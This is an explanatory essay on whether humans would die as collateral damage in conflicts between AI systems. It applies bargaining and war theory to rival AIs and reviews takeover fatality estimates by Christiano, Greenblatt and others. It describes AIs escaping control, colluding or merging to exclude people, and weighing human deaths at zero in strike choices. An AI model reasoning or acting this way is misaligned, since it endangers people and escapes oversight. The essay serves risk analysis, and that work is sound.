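# Humans as Collateral Damage in Conflict Between AI Systems

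## What does it mean for people to be collateral damage between AI systems?

In the military sense, collateral damage is harm that a fighting party causes without aiming to. Some writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence apply the idea to wars between AI systems in which humans are the bystanders. Most of this writing is argument rather than observation. It bears on a common reason for optimism about powerful AI, which is that there will be many such systems and some will stop the others from seizing power.

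In a simple hypothetical case, an AI system runs the factories, data centres and power contracts of a large chip manufacturer, and its only objective is chip output. Another system, which an investment fund trained to maximise returns, has escaped the fund's control, copied itself into data centres on three continents and begun to take over power stations. Both need the same electricity and processors. When the fund's system breaks into the manufacturer's data centres, the manufacturer's system attacks the high-voltage lines that feed its opponent's largest sites. Those lines also supply water pumps, hospitals and cold stores for about forty million people. The attack succeeds and the conflict ends within days, but the water pumps stay off for months.

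In this story, the manufacturer's system is the defender, the AI that resists another AI's attempt to take power, whatever its motive. The fund's system is its rival. Both are indifferent AIs, which give human welfare no weight of its own. An indifferent AI does not aim to harm anyone, but it will not give up anything to protect them. The people who die from lack of water are collateral damage because the defender did not target them and would have done just as well if they had all lived.

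People can survive in a much narrower range of conditions than machines can, so a fight between AI systems can leave both systems running and the people around them without the means to live. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list what people need: breathable air, liquid water, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and a supply of chemically complex food. Engineers already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that people could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, and that an AI able to transform the planet would probably bring about one of those states unless somebody made an effort to prevent it. They compare an arbitrarily generated AI of this kind to an arbitrarily generated planet. That comparison is too strong for war, because a fighting AI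 starts with an Earth where people live and changes it as far as the fight requires, but the difference between what people and machines can survive still applies.

### Other ways an AI could kill people

An AI might kill people because they are a threat to it. The usual reason, given in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that people who have built one superintelligence can build a competitor to it, and killing them looks easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent that. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that mass killing could raise the chance that a takeover succeeds, or help an AI to keep power afterwards. In these cases the deaths serve the AI's goals, so if the intended victims survive, its plan has partly failed and it has a reason to try again. An AI fighting another AI loses nothing when people survive the collateral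 damage. This difference matters in practice because shelters, food stocks and spare generators protect people much better against an AI that is not looking for them.

Industrial expansion could kill people even without a fight between AIs. After an uncontested takeover, an AI with no rival of similar strength may build factories and power plants faster than the Earth can absorb. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions boiling the oceans and taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, and a reply posted under *But why would the AI kill us?* blames speed, since growing as fast as possible wrecks the human habitat and kills people incidentally. These deaths resemble collateral damage in that nobody is targeted, but an AI without a rival is not rushing to build for a war. If two AIs are racing to outbuild each other for a war, the people who die of the pollution or heat are part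 of that war's collateral damage, because the war sets the pace of construction.

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts that people would die passively from explosive industrial growth. He argues that they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. If he is right, AIs would kill some people deliberately rather than as a side effect, because people who sabotage power plants are a threat. The same could happen in a war between AIs once people start taking sides or wrecking both sides' equipment.

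Hostage-taking works only if someone cares about the hostages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the forms that AI conflict could take, with threats directed at people or at AI systems that act on their behalf. Between two indifferent AIs, a threat to kill people would not work, because neither would give up anything to prevent it. The threat could still sway a human government that controls a power grid or an army, or an AI that valued human life. Indifference protects people a little in this respect, because an attacker gains nothing by threatening them to sway an indifferent AI.

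### The hope that AI systems will police one another

The worry about collateral damage responds to the hope that AI systems will be safe if they have no drive to dominate. Both views appear in a well-known online argument that The Next Web (2019) reported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an opinion piece that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a machine could harm people without such a drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable a person who might switch it off, since it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

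LeCun's main reply, which a reader preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, was that designers would have to be foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective. He also proposed further lines of defence, including a machine designed solely to neutralise the dangerous one. He wrote that, given similar computing resources, this machine would "win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such systems to the police rather than the military, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. Zador suggested "protector robots" whose sole aim would be to prevent other robots from killing people, and which would be at least as well armed as those robots. Russell called Zador's answer "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, took Russell to mean that the protectors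 would carry weapons and might also have the wrong objective.

Zador's protector has the goal of human survival, while LeCun's neutraliser, as he words it, has the goal of defeating another machine. Read literally, the neutraliser is an indifferent AI, because its goal doesn't mention bystanders. LeCun would presumably have added safeguards for people, having just called it stupid to omit them. But he offered the neutraliser for the case in which safeguards fail, so it is awkward to rely on the neutraliser's own safeguards to protect bystanders. The police comparison hides this difficulty because human police already work under rules about bystanders. An officer who stops a gunman by firing through a crowd has done the job badly, whereas a machine whose only task was to stop the gunman would have fully succeeded.

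The usual hope is that the defender will fight, that it will win, and that people will survive. Any of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true.

A defending AI may settle rather than fight. Two AIs that are indifferent to people could divide the world's computing and energy between them and leave people out of the deal. Bargaining theory, the study of when parties settle and when they go to war, gives reasons to expect such deals and reasons they break down.

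If the defender does fight, its chance of winning depends largely on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack. The concept comes from the study of war between states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that the arms that make one state safer often make its neighbour less safe, even when both want only safety. This dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage, and when observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds, and geography and technology influence which one states are in.

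Later theorists have questioned whether an advantage to offence is always bad for the parties. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence is very strong, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter attack. It falls as attack gets easier, then rises again. The model has no bystanders, however, so it doesn't show how people would fare in a conflict between AI systems. A strong defence protects only what the defender chooses to defend. An AI system with copies of itself in a hundred buried data centres could be almost impossible to destroy while the cities above them had no protection.

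Whether people survive then turns on the methods, and so on the cost of restraint: what a fighter gives up, in chance of winning or in its eventual share of resources, by using methods that spare people. Suppose the manufacturer's system in the opening story has two plans. Cutting the high-voltage lines gives it a 70 per cent chance of victory, and attacking only the rival's own equipment gives it 65 per cent. Restraint costs it five percentage points. Suppose also that, given victory, the population comes through with a probability of 30 per cent under the first plan and 90 per cent under the second. For the route to safety that the hope describes, the probability is a product:

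P(fights) × P(wins, given that it fights) × P(people survive, given that it fights and wins)

If the fight is certain, cutting the lines gives a 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 per cent, chance that the defender wins and people survive. Sparing them gives 0.65 × 0.90, or about 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, and people might also survive in other ways, for instance if the rival won and left them alone. Still, the example shows that a choice that barely matters to the defender can matter a great deal to everyone else. A defender that cares only about its chance of victory cuts the lines, and it would do so even if the gap were one point instead of five. Better odds for the defender are therefore not automatically good news for people, since the same decision can raise the defender's chance of winning and lower people's chance of surviving if it wins.

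### How the worry took shape

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The idea of a war between AI systems that people would not survive also appears in more formal work, including Critch and Krueger's ARCHES, a survey of twenty-nine research directions and their bearing on human extinction. Its central concept is prepotent AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of humans could stop. Such a system counts as misaligned if people cannot survive its deployment.

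As part of a proposal for classifying and detecting relationships between AI systems, Critch and Krueger consider a case in which a war between two systems leaves the environment unsurvivable. They argue that if warring development teams built the two systems, the systems together are a misaligned prepotent AI. Considering them together is useful because the danger comes from their interaction. Either system might have left people alive if it had been the only one, so a safety test that examined each separately could miss the risk.

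Critch and Krueger also distinguish such wars by who is responsible. There may be no single responsible team, one team may knowingly make the war unsurvivable by joining it, or the war or its intensity may surprise the developers. They suggest "peacekeeping" AI systems that would detect violent relationships between hostile teams and enforce peace. For accidental wars, they suggest warning the developers, who could then recall their systems. They add that if research shows that relationships between very powerful systems are manageable, such systems might keep one another in check for the safety of humanity. If the relationships prove too complex to make safe, they think researchers should advise building only one such system, or none. They present these as possibilities to prepare for, not as a forecast, and they leave open how a peacekeeper would enforce peace. A peacekeeper strong enough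 to stop two powerful AIs could do a great deal of damage in the process.

Five years later, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues classed conflict as a separate risk of systems with many AI agents. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people would rather they competed. They also observe that AIs can come into conflict even when each is aligned with its own user or owner, if those users and owners want different things.

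Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, and an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no party could do better without another doing worse. If two AIs fight over 100 units of generating capacity and destroy 20, leaving each with 40, the outcome is a conflict because an even split would have given each 50. The definition also includes lawsuits, wars and the exhaustion of a shared fishery.

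The definition concerns waste from the parties' point of view, and people may not be among the parties. Suppose the two AIs agree on the even split and then cover the world's farmland with solar panels to have more to divide. Neither could gain except at the other's expense, so by this definition they are not in conflict, even though the people who lived off the farmland starve.

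## Would rival AI systems fight, or reach a deal?

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. If both can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on something like its expected result and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments fight anyway, and later writers have applied his answer to AI systems.

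### Why a deal should exist

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want the same prize, such as all the generating capacity on a continent, and it is worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and the war costs each of them 10 in wrecked equipment and diverted effort. A's expected result from fighting is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40

and B's is the same. A gains from any peaceful split that gives it more than 40. B also needs more than 40, so A's share has to stay below 60. Every split between those two figures is better for both than war.

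Let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the losses war would cause each side, whoever wins. A prefers a share x to fighting when x > p − c_A, and B prefers to give A that share when x < p + c_B. Because both losses are positive, some x always meets both conditions. Unequal strength shifts this range but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning is 80 per cent and each side's losses equal 10 per cent of the prize, both sides prefer a deal that gives A between 70 and 90 per cent, and B does better to accept the remainder than to fight for more.

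The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred all-or-nothing to a safe share, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might prefer to gamble if it could achieve its goal only with near-total control. Suppose the value of a share is its percentage squared, divided by 100, so that half the prize is worth only 25 while war is still worth 40. Each system then needs about 63% of the prize to stay at peace, and no split can give both that much. Both would still prefer an agreed coin toss for the whole prize, which is worth 50 to each and destroys nothing, but it would be difficult to get the loser to hand the prize over.

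This calculation counts only the fighters' own losses. If the war also killed a billion people, the range of acceptable deals between two AIs indifferent to human deaths would still run from 40 to 60, so those deaths would give them no extra reason to settle. The range narrows when the fighters stand to lose less. If each AI had backup copies in safe places, it might lose 1 rather than 10, and then only splits between 49 and 51 would be better than fighting for both. A small mistake about the odds of winning could then rule out a deal. Wars that would do little harm to the AI systems fighting them are therefore among the hardest for those systems to avoid by bargaining, even if they would be ruinous for people.

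### When each side hides its strength

If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent, each expects 55 from war, and their demands add up to 110. Two rational parties with the same evidence should not disagree like this, and if their evidence differs, they could share it. Fearon concludes that ignorance alone cannot explain the war. Each side must know something that the other doesn't and have a reason to hide or exaggerate it.

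His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his forces a fifty-fifty chance if they attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and explaining its war plan in full would have helped Russia defeat it. AI systems that fight with software would face a severe form of the same problem. An AI could prove its strength by revealing a flaw in its rival's defences, but the rival would then repair the flaw.

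AI systems, however, may be able to disclose information in ways that governments cannot. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series on conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability or better across most tasks. One part of it, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, proposes that each system copy itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would then report only what the bargain requires, such as the odds of victory, without revealing a secret weapon. Alternatively, one system could disclose everything on condition that the other has already bound itself not to exploit the information, and the two could then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war. If both sides can make conditional disclosures and binding commitments,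 an outcome without waste is always available to them.

Clifton gives several reasons why this might fail in practice. A system would need time to redesign itself to be transparent, and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can examine another system's workings or build a reliable successor. Very complex systems might have no short, checkable description of how willing they are to fight. The first two problems apply to the early years of advanced AI, when the systems would probably still depend on the same power grids and supply chains as people. A war at that stage could therefore be especially dangerous for bystanders.

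The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity, and argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. Two AIs judging each other's strength would face the same problems, though they might be better than people at interpreting one another. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident because many of them doubt that AI could ever be a real opponent, but this reason doesn't apply to a conflict between AIs. His worry that the two sides would analyse evidence differently only partly applies, because two AIs with similar training might agree on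 the odds more readily than either would with a human general.

### Promises that nobody enforces

A and B may agree about the odds and still fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. The problem is worst when striking first gives a large advantage.

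AI systems might be able to keep a deal without an outside enforcer. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the expectation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that the systems will read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared goal that gives each of them as much control over the future as it could otherwise expect. Clifton describes a similar "value handshake", in which the parties build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Once the successor holds all the power, neither party can break the treaty. Reaching that point is harder, because each side has to check that the code it reads is the code that actually runs, and neither will want to disarm first.

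More credible commitments can also cause fights. Suppose A commits to fight unless it gets at least 55, hoping that B will give way. If B has made the same commitment before learning of A's, their demands total 110 and they must fight, although both would have accepted an even split. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and points out that greater credibility can't eliminate them, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have done. A possible remedy is a clause that requires another round of bargaining before any fight if commitments clash, but both sides would need to have adopted it in time. Clifton also warns that modest improvements in credibility could do harm, for instance by making systems more willing to make threats and carry them out.

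Training could add to the danger by making systems more inclined to fight. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can do well by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. A system that kept this habit after deployment would count a rival's losses partly as gains, so it would accept fewer ways of dividing what is in dispute. Clifton considers outright spite, the extreme case, quite unlikely, but a milder version would still narrow the range of possible deals.

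### Fast growth

Goldstein puts great weight on changes in relative power. For example, suppose the prize yields 100 in each of three years. A and B are evenly matched this year, but B is improving so quickly that it would be certain to win a war from next year on. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize for the remaining years. If they fight now, each expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. Splitting the prize evenly every year would give each 150, so both would prefer that. But next year B will be able to seize the remaining 200 while losing only 10, so it will never leave A more than 10 of it. Even if B hands over all of this year's 100, A can count on at most 110 from peace, so it does better to attack now. B would gladly promise to keep sharing, but A has no reason to believe the promise.

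Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down, and that this pattern lies behind several kinds of war that look different. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts from AI. More data and computing power have steadily made systems more capable, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. He argues that sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because when power shifts gradually, rational parties can sometimes adjust a bargain bit by bit.

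In a war between AI and humanity, the AI side is the one growing stronger. When two AIs face each other, both may grow, and if they keep pace closely, the odds don't change and the problem goes away. But a single breakthrough could put either system in A's position, falling behind its rival, and neither could be sure beforehand which it would be. B could offer to stop improving or to compensate A later, but it would have to bind itself to the offer. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems learn to make binding commitments before their relative strength begins to shift.

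Some bargains change the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it, and whether people may keep an off switch for AI systems. For two AIs, the obvious case is computing power. If A gives B 60% of the world's processors today, B may use them to become stronger and demand 70% tomorrow. An agreement about processors would have to cover what each side does with them, which is much harder to check than how many each side holds.

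Indivisible stakes are probably less of a problem for AI systems than for governments. Electricity, land and processors divide easily, and an AI doesn't have voters who would punish it for giving up a holy site. Even two systems that want unlimited resources don't have to fight until one is left, since each would usually prefer a secure half of everything to a risky, destructive fight for all of it. Fearon accepts that a dispute such as who should sit on a throne could in theory leave no room for compromise, but he thinks that payments, concessions on other issues or a lottery can usually divide what looks indivisible. Powell goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes can't be divided. Clifton points out, however, that the loser of a lottery can still fight unless something binds it to the result.

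### Limits on the fighting

Even parties that go to war may agree to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Choosing limited war makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Limited war and total war are both stable, because once both sides have chosen the same one, neither gains by switching alone.

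The economist Thomas Schelling argued that parties reach the better outcome through focal points, solutions so conspicuous that each side expects the other to choose them. Examples include a shoreline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein stresses that such limits work best when the two sides are alike. A government spares enemy civilians partly because it has civilians of its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for people to spare in return. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, where an attack on the machines would kill people nearby.

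Two AI systems, by contrast, would be very much alike. They could agree to leave each other's backup copies alone, or to spare the chip factories that both will need after the war, and each could answer a violation in kind. In this respect, a war between AIs might be easier to limit than a war between AI and humanity. But the limits would protect whatever the fighters value, and two AIs indifferent to people would have no reason to agree on limits that protect them. If A destroys a city in which B owns nothing, B has no reason to retaliate. Goldstein mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists". In Goldstein's version, a list could match each human city to a particular computing cluster that its attacker would forfeit. This could deter an AI at war with humanity, because people would want to enforce the list, but in a war between two indifferent AIs, neither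 side would want to enforce it.

### What different writers expect

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect sufficiently capable AI systems to coordinate with one another and leave people out. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that several systems might avoid wasteful competition by building a single successor to represent their combined goals, or even by fusing their minds. They also think it plausible that one AI would dominate from the start. A companion page, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares people who play AIs off against each other to children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths. The children benefit from the feuds only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that misaligned systems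 would try hardest to collude when people were close to building a superintelligence that shared human goals, since such a superintelligence would end their last chance at the resources they want.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson finds it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into one system. Clifton's obstacles partly support his view, at least for early systems that cannot yet inspect one another. But people could lose out even if the systems never fully merged. European empires fought one another for centuries and still settled many of their disputes at the expense of the people who lived on the land.

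Others expect coexistence. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, using examples from nature, that powerful agents with clashing goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that a world with several AGIs tends to be safer than a world with one. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to rob people, even if it were easy, because all owners benefit from stable property rights and would fear being robbed next. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that such rights would suit systems with lasting desires across many contexts, which he doesn't think current systems have. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also favour letting AIs own property and make contracts, as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma between AIs and people.

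Assadi's mechanism depends on whether AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing each other. If the line between AIs and humans is as clear to them as it is to us, they could protect property among themselves and ignore everyone else's, much as slave-holding societies enforced contracts between free citizens. The argument looks stronger for a transitional period when AIs hold their wealth through human courts and banks and would lose it if those institutions collapsed.

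A darker expectation is that one AI would destroy its competitors before any negotiation began. A writer who signs as A. Nobody argues that people would see no battle, only some highly advanced AI systems that suddenly fail without explanation. This fits the logic of shifting power, since a rival is easiest to remove while it is weak. This prediction is hard to test because complicated software also fails for ordinary reasons. A fight that ended this quickly might hurt few bystanders, but it would leave the winner without a rival to check it.

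These are all forecasts about systems that nobody has yet observed. Who is right depends largely on whether AI systems can verify each other's promises before they can do each other serious damage. If they can, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that they would reach a deal. If not, the reasons for war that Fearon found among states also apply to AI systems, and fast growth makes those reasons stronger.

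### What people would get from a deal

A deal would spare people the fighting, and perhaps the arms race before it. But a defender that accepts half of everything has stopped resisting its rival, and if the two systems merge, people end up much as they would after an uncontested takeover.

The prize may also include things that people need to live. Suppose that people could survive on 2 of the 100 units in the first example. An even split of the whole prize leaves them nothing. Setting aside 2 units for them would reduce each AI's share by only 1, a tenth of what it saves by avoiding war. Both AIs would still do much better than if they fought, but in the model they have no reason to set the units aside. Fearon's bargaining range contains only the shares that the two parties would accept, and people affect it only if they have bargaining power themselves.

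People's prospects change if one of the AIs cares about them even slightly. In a war, that concern survives only if the AI that has it wins, whereas a merger of the kind Yudkowsky describes makes it part of the shared goal, weighted by that AI's strength. Even a small weight may be enough to keep people alive if doing so takes few enough resources. Because the shared goal combines the original ones, merging two AIs that are indifferent to people produces another indifferent AI.

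## What would it cost an indifferent defender to spare people?

If bargaining fails and the defender fights, it still has to choose how. Sparing people can mean giving up almost nothing or a large part of everything at stake, depending mostly on how evenly matched the two sides are and how fast they are growing.

### Choosing a method

The defender's payoff from any method of fighting is roughly

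payoff = chance of winning × stake − own losses − weight on human life × deaths

The stake is what the winner will control after the war. The defender's own losses include wrecked machines and lost electricity. The weight on human life is how much the defender would give up to prevent one death. For an indifferent AI this weight is zero, so the term for human deaths is zero however many people die.

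Suppose the stake is worth 100 and the defender has three methods to choose from. The figures are invented.

| Method | Chance of winning | Own losses | Deaths | Payoff to an indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack on the rival's own machines | 90% | 5 | 0.1 million | 85 |
| Shutting down power grids that everyone shares | 95% | 20 | 100 million | 75 |
| Strike that ruins the environment | 97% | 8 | 4 billion | 89 |

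The grid shutdown would kill a hundred million people and win more often than the targeted attack. The defender rejects it because it runs on the same grids and would lose 20 without them. It launches the strike in the last row, which would kill four billion people, because the strike would destroy nothing it needs. Sparing those people would leave it with 85 instead of 89, a loss of 4.

The strike adds 3 more to the defender's losses than the targeted attack does, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than three percentage points. Here it raises that chance by seven. A much stronger defender might win 99 per cent of the time with the targeted attack, for a payoff of 94, while even a strike certain to succeed would bring only 92. That defender would spare people without caring about them. But suppose the rival has protected its machines so well that the targeted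 attack wins only half the time, while the strike still wins 90 per cent of the time. Leaving the grids aside, the payoffs are then 45 and 82, so restraint lowers the defender's payoff by 37.

Time pressure alone could bring the defender close to that position. Suppose the targeted attack takes a year to prepare, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival launches a decisive attack first. The defender would then have only a 54 per cent chance of carrying out its plan, and its overall chance of winning would fall from 90 to about 49 per cent. A strike that is ready today would avoid that loss. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, a commenter makes a similar argument about nuclear war. An AI that could rebuild with a few robots and power stations might provoke a nuclear exchange as the fastest route to power, and it would have more reason to take that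 risk if another AI with different goals could launch its own coup at any moment.

A little concern for people would not change the defender's choice in these examples. An AI would prefer the targeted attack only if it valued the roughly four billion lives at more than 4 per cent of everything it is fighting for in the first version, or more than 37 per cent in the second. An AI willing to give up only a thousandth of the stake to keep everyone alive would launch the strike in both cases.

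When restraint lowers the defender's expected result by only 4, however, a misjudgement could change its choice. If the defender overrates the targeted attack by five percentage points, it expects 90 from it and chooses it, and four billion people live because of the error. If the targeted attack were really the better choice, underrating it could kill them. With a gap of 37, the defender would have to make a much larger error for the mistake to save people.

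A fully indifferent defender will also accept any number of extra deaths for any gain at all. Suppose a milder strike would kill 400 million people and win 96.9 per cent of the time, with the same losses of 8. Its payoff is 88.9, a tenth of a point below the harsher strike's, so the defender prefers the harsher strike even though it kills 3.6 billion more people. Greenblatt has asked whether killing 90 per cent of people in a takeover would improve an AI's odds over killing 30 per cent. If the extra killing adds nothing, an indifferent AI has no reason to do it. It also has no reason to look for a milder method if looking takes any time or resources.

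### Cheap for AIs as a whole

An AI would seem to give up much less by sparing people in peacetime than during a war. In a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano urged Soares to put numbers on the argument. Christiano himself guessed that AIs could get only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

Most of that gain would come from saved time. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He thought the delay would be only hours or days if AI capability rose very suddenly, which he finds implausible.

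A month's delay would lose an AI very little because the region it could reach is vast and shrinks slowly. The universe is expanding, so an AI that starts to spread later will reach fewer galaxies. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) puts the loss from each year's delay at about one part in five billion. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. The region that a spacecraft leaving now could reach, even at close to the speed of light, has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region's volume shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 66 billion, which is well within Christiano's range.

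Almost any motive would be enough to spare people if doing so took only a trillionth of available resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. According to an estimate in a reply in the same discussion, even assigning several superintelligent guards to every person, to stop anyone from building a competing AI, would take far less than a trillionth of the resources available.

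These are all losses to AIs as a group, and Christiano thought that war between AIs would change the calculation. AIs together gain almost nothing if they all expand a few days sooner, but one that expands a few days before its rival may get a much larger share of the total. An AI at war may also need to seize land, power or materials that people depend on. Christiano regarded killings by weaker AIs during a takeover as basically the same problem, since weaker AIs might also find it hard to win without harming people.

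War could also change how valuable people's surroundings are to an AI. Soares recalls, without having redone the calculation, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error even compared with the loss from a month's delay. He is surely right about an AI planning over billions of years, but ten days' worth of extra energy might matter a great deal in a war that lasts a few weeks. As Soares says, harvesting the living world is worthwhile for an indifferent AI if it yields more energy than it uses.

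### What a month's delay does to a race

Suppose two AIs have equal industrial capacity, which doubles every T days. If one stops building for d days so that people can get to safety, then resumes growing at the same rate, it will have r = 2^(−d/T) times its rival's capacity from then on. Its share of their combined capacity falls from 50 per cent to r / (1 + r).

| Capacity doubles every | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause | Share after a one-year pause |
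|---|---|---|---|
| year | 49.9% | 49% | 33% |
| 30 days | 48% | 33% | 0.02% |
| week | 43% | 5% | practically nothing |

An AI that pauses for a month falls only slightly behind an equal rival if capacity doubles once a year. If capacity doubles every month, it ends up with half its rival's capacity and a third of the total. If capacity doubles every week, the rival ends up almost twenty times as large. At any of these growth rates, AIs as a whole lose about one part in 66 billion of what they could eventually reach over the same 30 days.

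A share of capacity is only a rough guide to the chance of winning. If the two were equal, pausing for a month when capacity doubles monthly would lower the defender's chance by 17 percentage points. If a slight lead were enough to win, even the small loss in the top row could mean defeat. If defence is much easier than attack, an AI with a third of the total capacity might hold out indefinitely, and restraint would then do little to reduce its chances even in a fast race.

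The table is also based on growth that continues without limit. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that real growth follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, and he lists energy, materials, capital, cooling and regulation among the limits on an AI's growth. If each AI had its own territory with a fixed limit, the one that paused would reach its limit a month late and lose almost nothing in the end. If both were racing for the same ore and land, the leader would claim most of it before the other arrived, and the loss would be permanent. An AI would therefore lose the most through restraint when the AIs are growing fast and have not yet divided up what they are fighting over.

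Both AIs could avoid the loss by pausing together. If their capacity doubles every month and they split a stake of 100 in proportion to capacity, each gets 50 whether both pause or both rush. If only one pauses, it gets 33 and the other gets 67. Each therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both rushing leaves them no better off than both pausing.

If each AI valued people's survival even slightly, say at a thousandth of a point, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint rush. Neither would pause alone for so little, and pausing alone might not save anyone, because the other AI would ruin the Earth anyway. The payoff formula multiplies the weight on human life only by the number of deaths that the defender's own restraint would prevent, which could be close to zero even if billions of people were about to die. Two fully indifferent AIs would have no reason to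 prefer a joint pause, since each would do equally well in a joint rush.

### How many people would die?

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs acting against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He expects about half of the people then living to die. He puts the chance of human extinction after such a takeover at about 25 per cent, which accounts for about half of the expected deaths. The rest come from outcomes in which humanity survives but about 35 per cent of people die on average.

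His figures rest on Christiano's point that sparing people would take little from the AIs. He gives about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have a motive strong enough to spare people, at least from being killed by industrial expansion. He adds separate figures for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to kill people.

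One reason he gives that a slight motive might fail is war, or something close to it. The motive would not be enough if several AIs were competing in a huge industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by keeping people alive. The figures in the table suggest that a race could easily meet that last condition. At monthly doubling, an AI that pauses for 30 days ends up with a third less than it would otherwise have had. Even at yearly doubling, it loses nearly 3 per cent, almost thirty million times a billionth.

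A stronger motive might not be enough either. Greenblatt counts an AI as strongly motivated if it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive, and he puts the chance of that at perhaps 30 per cent. An AI willing to give up only slightly more than a thousandth would still refuse to give up 3 per cent. He also says that a very small motive would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. The reassuring part of his estimate therefore applies to AIs that have already won, or that can trust one another to slow down.

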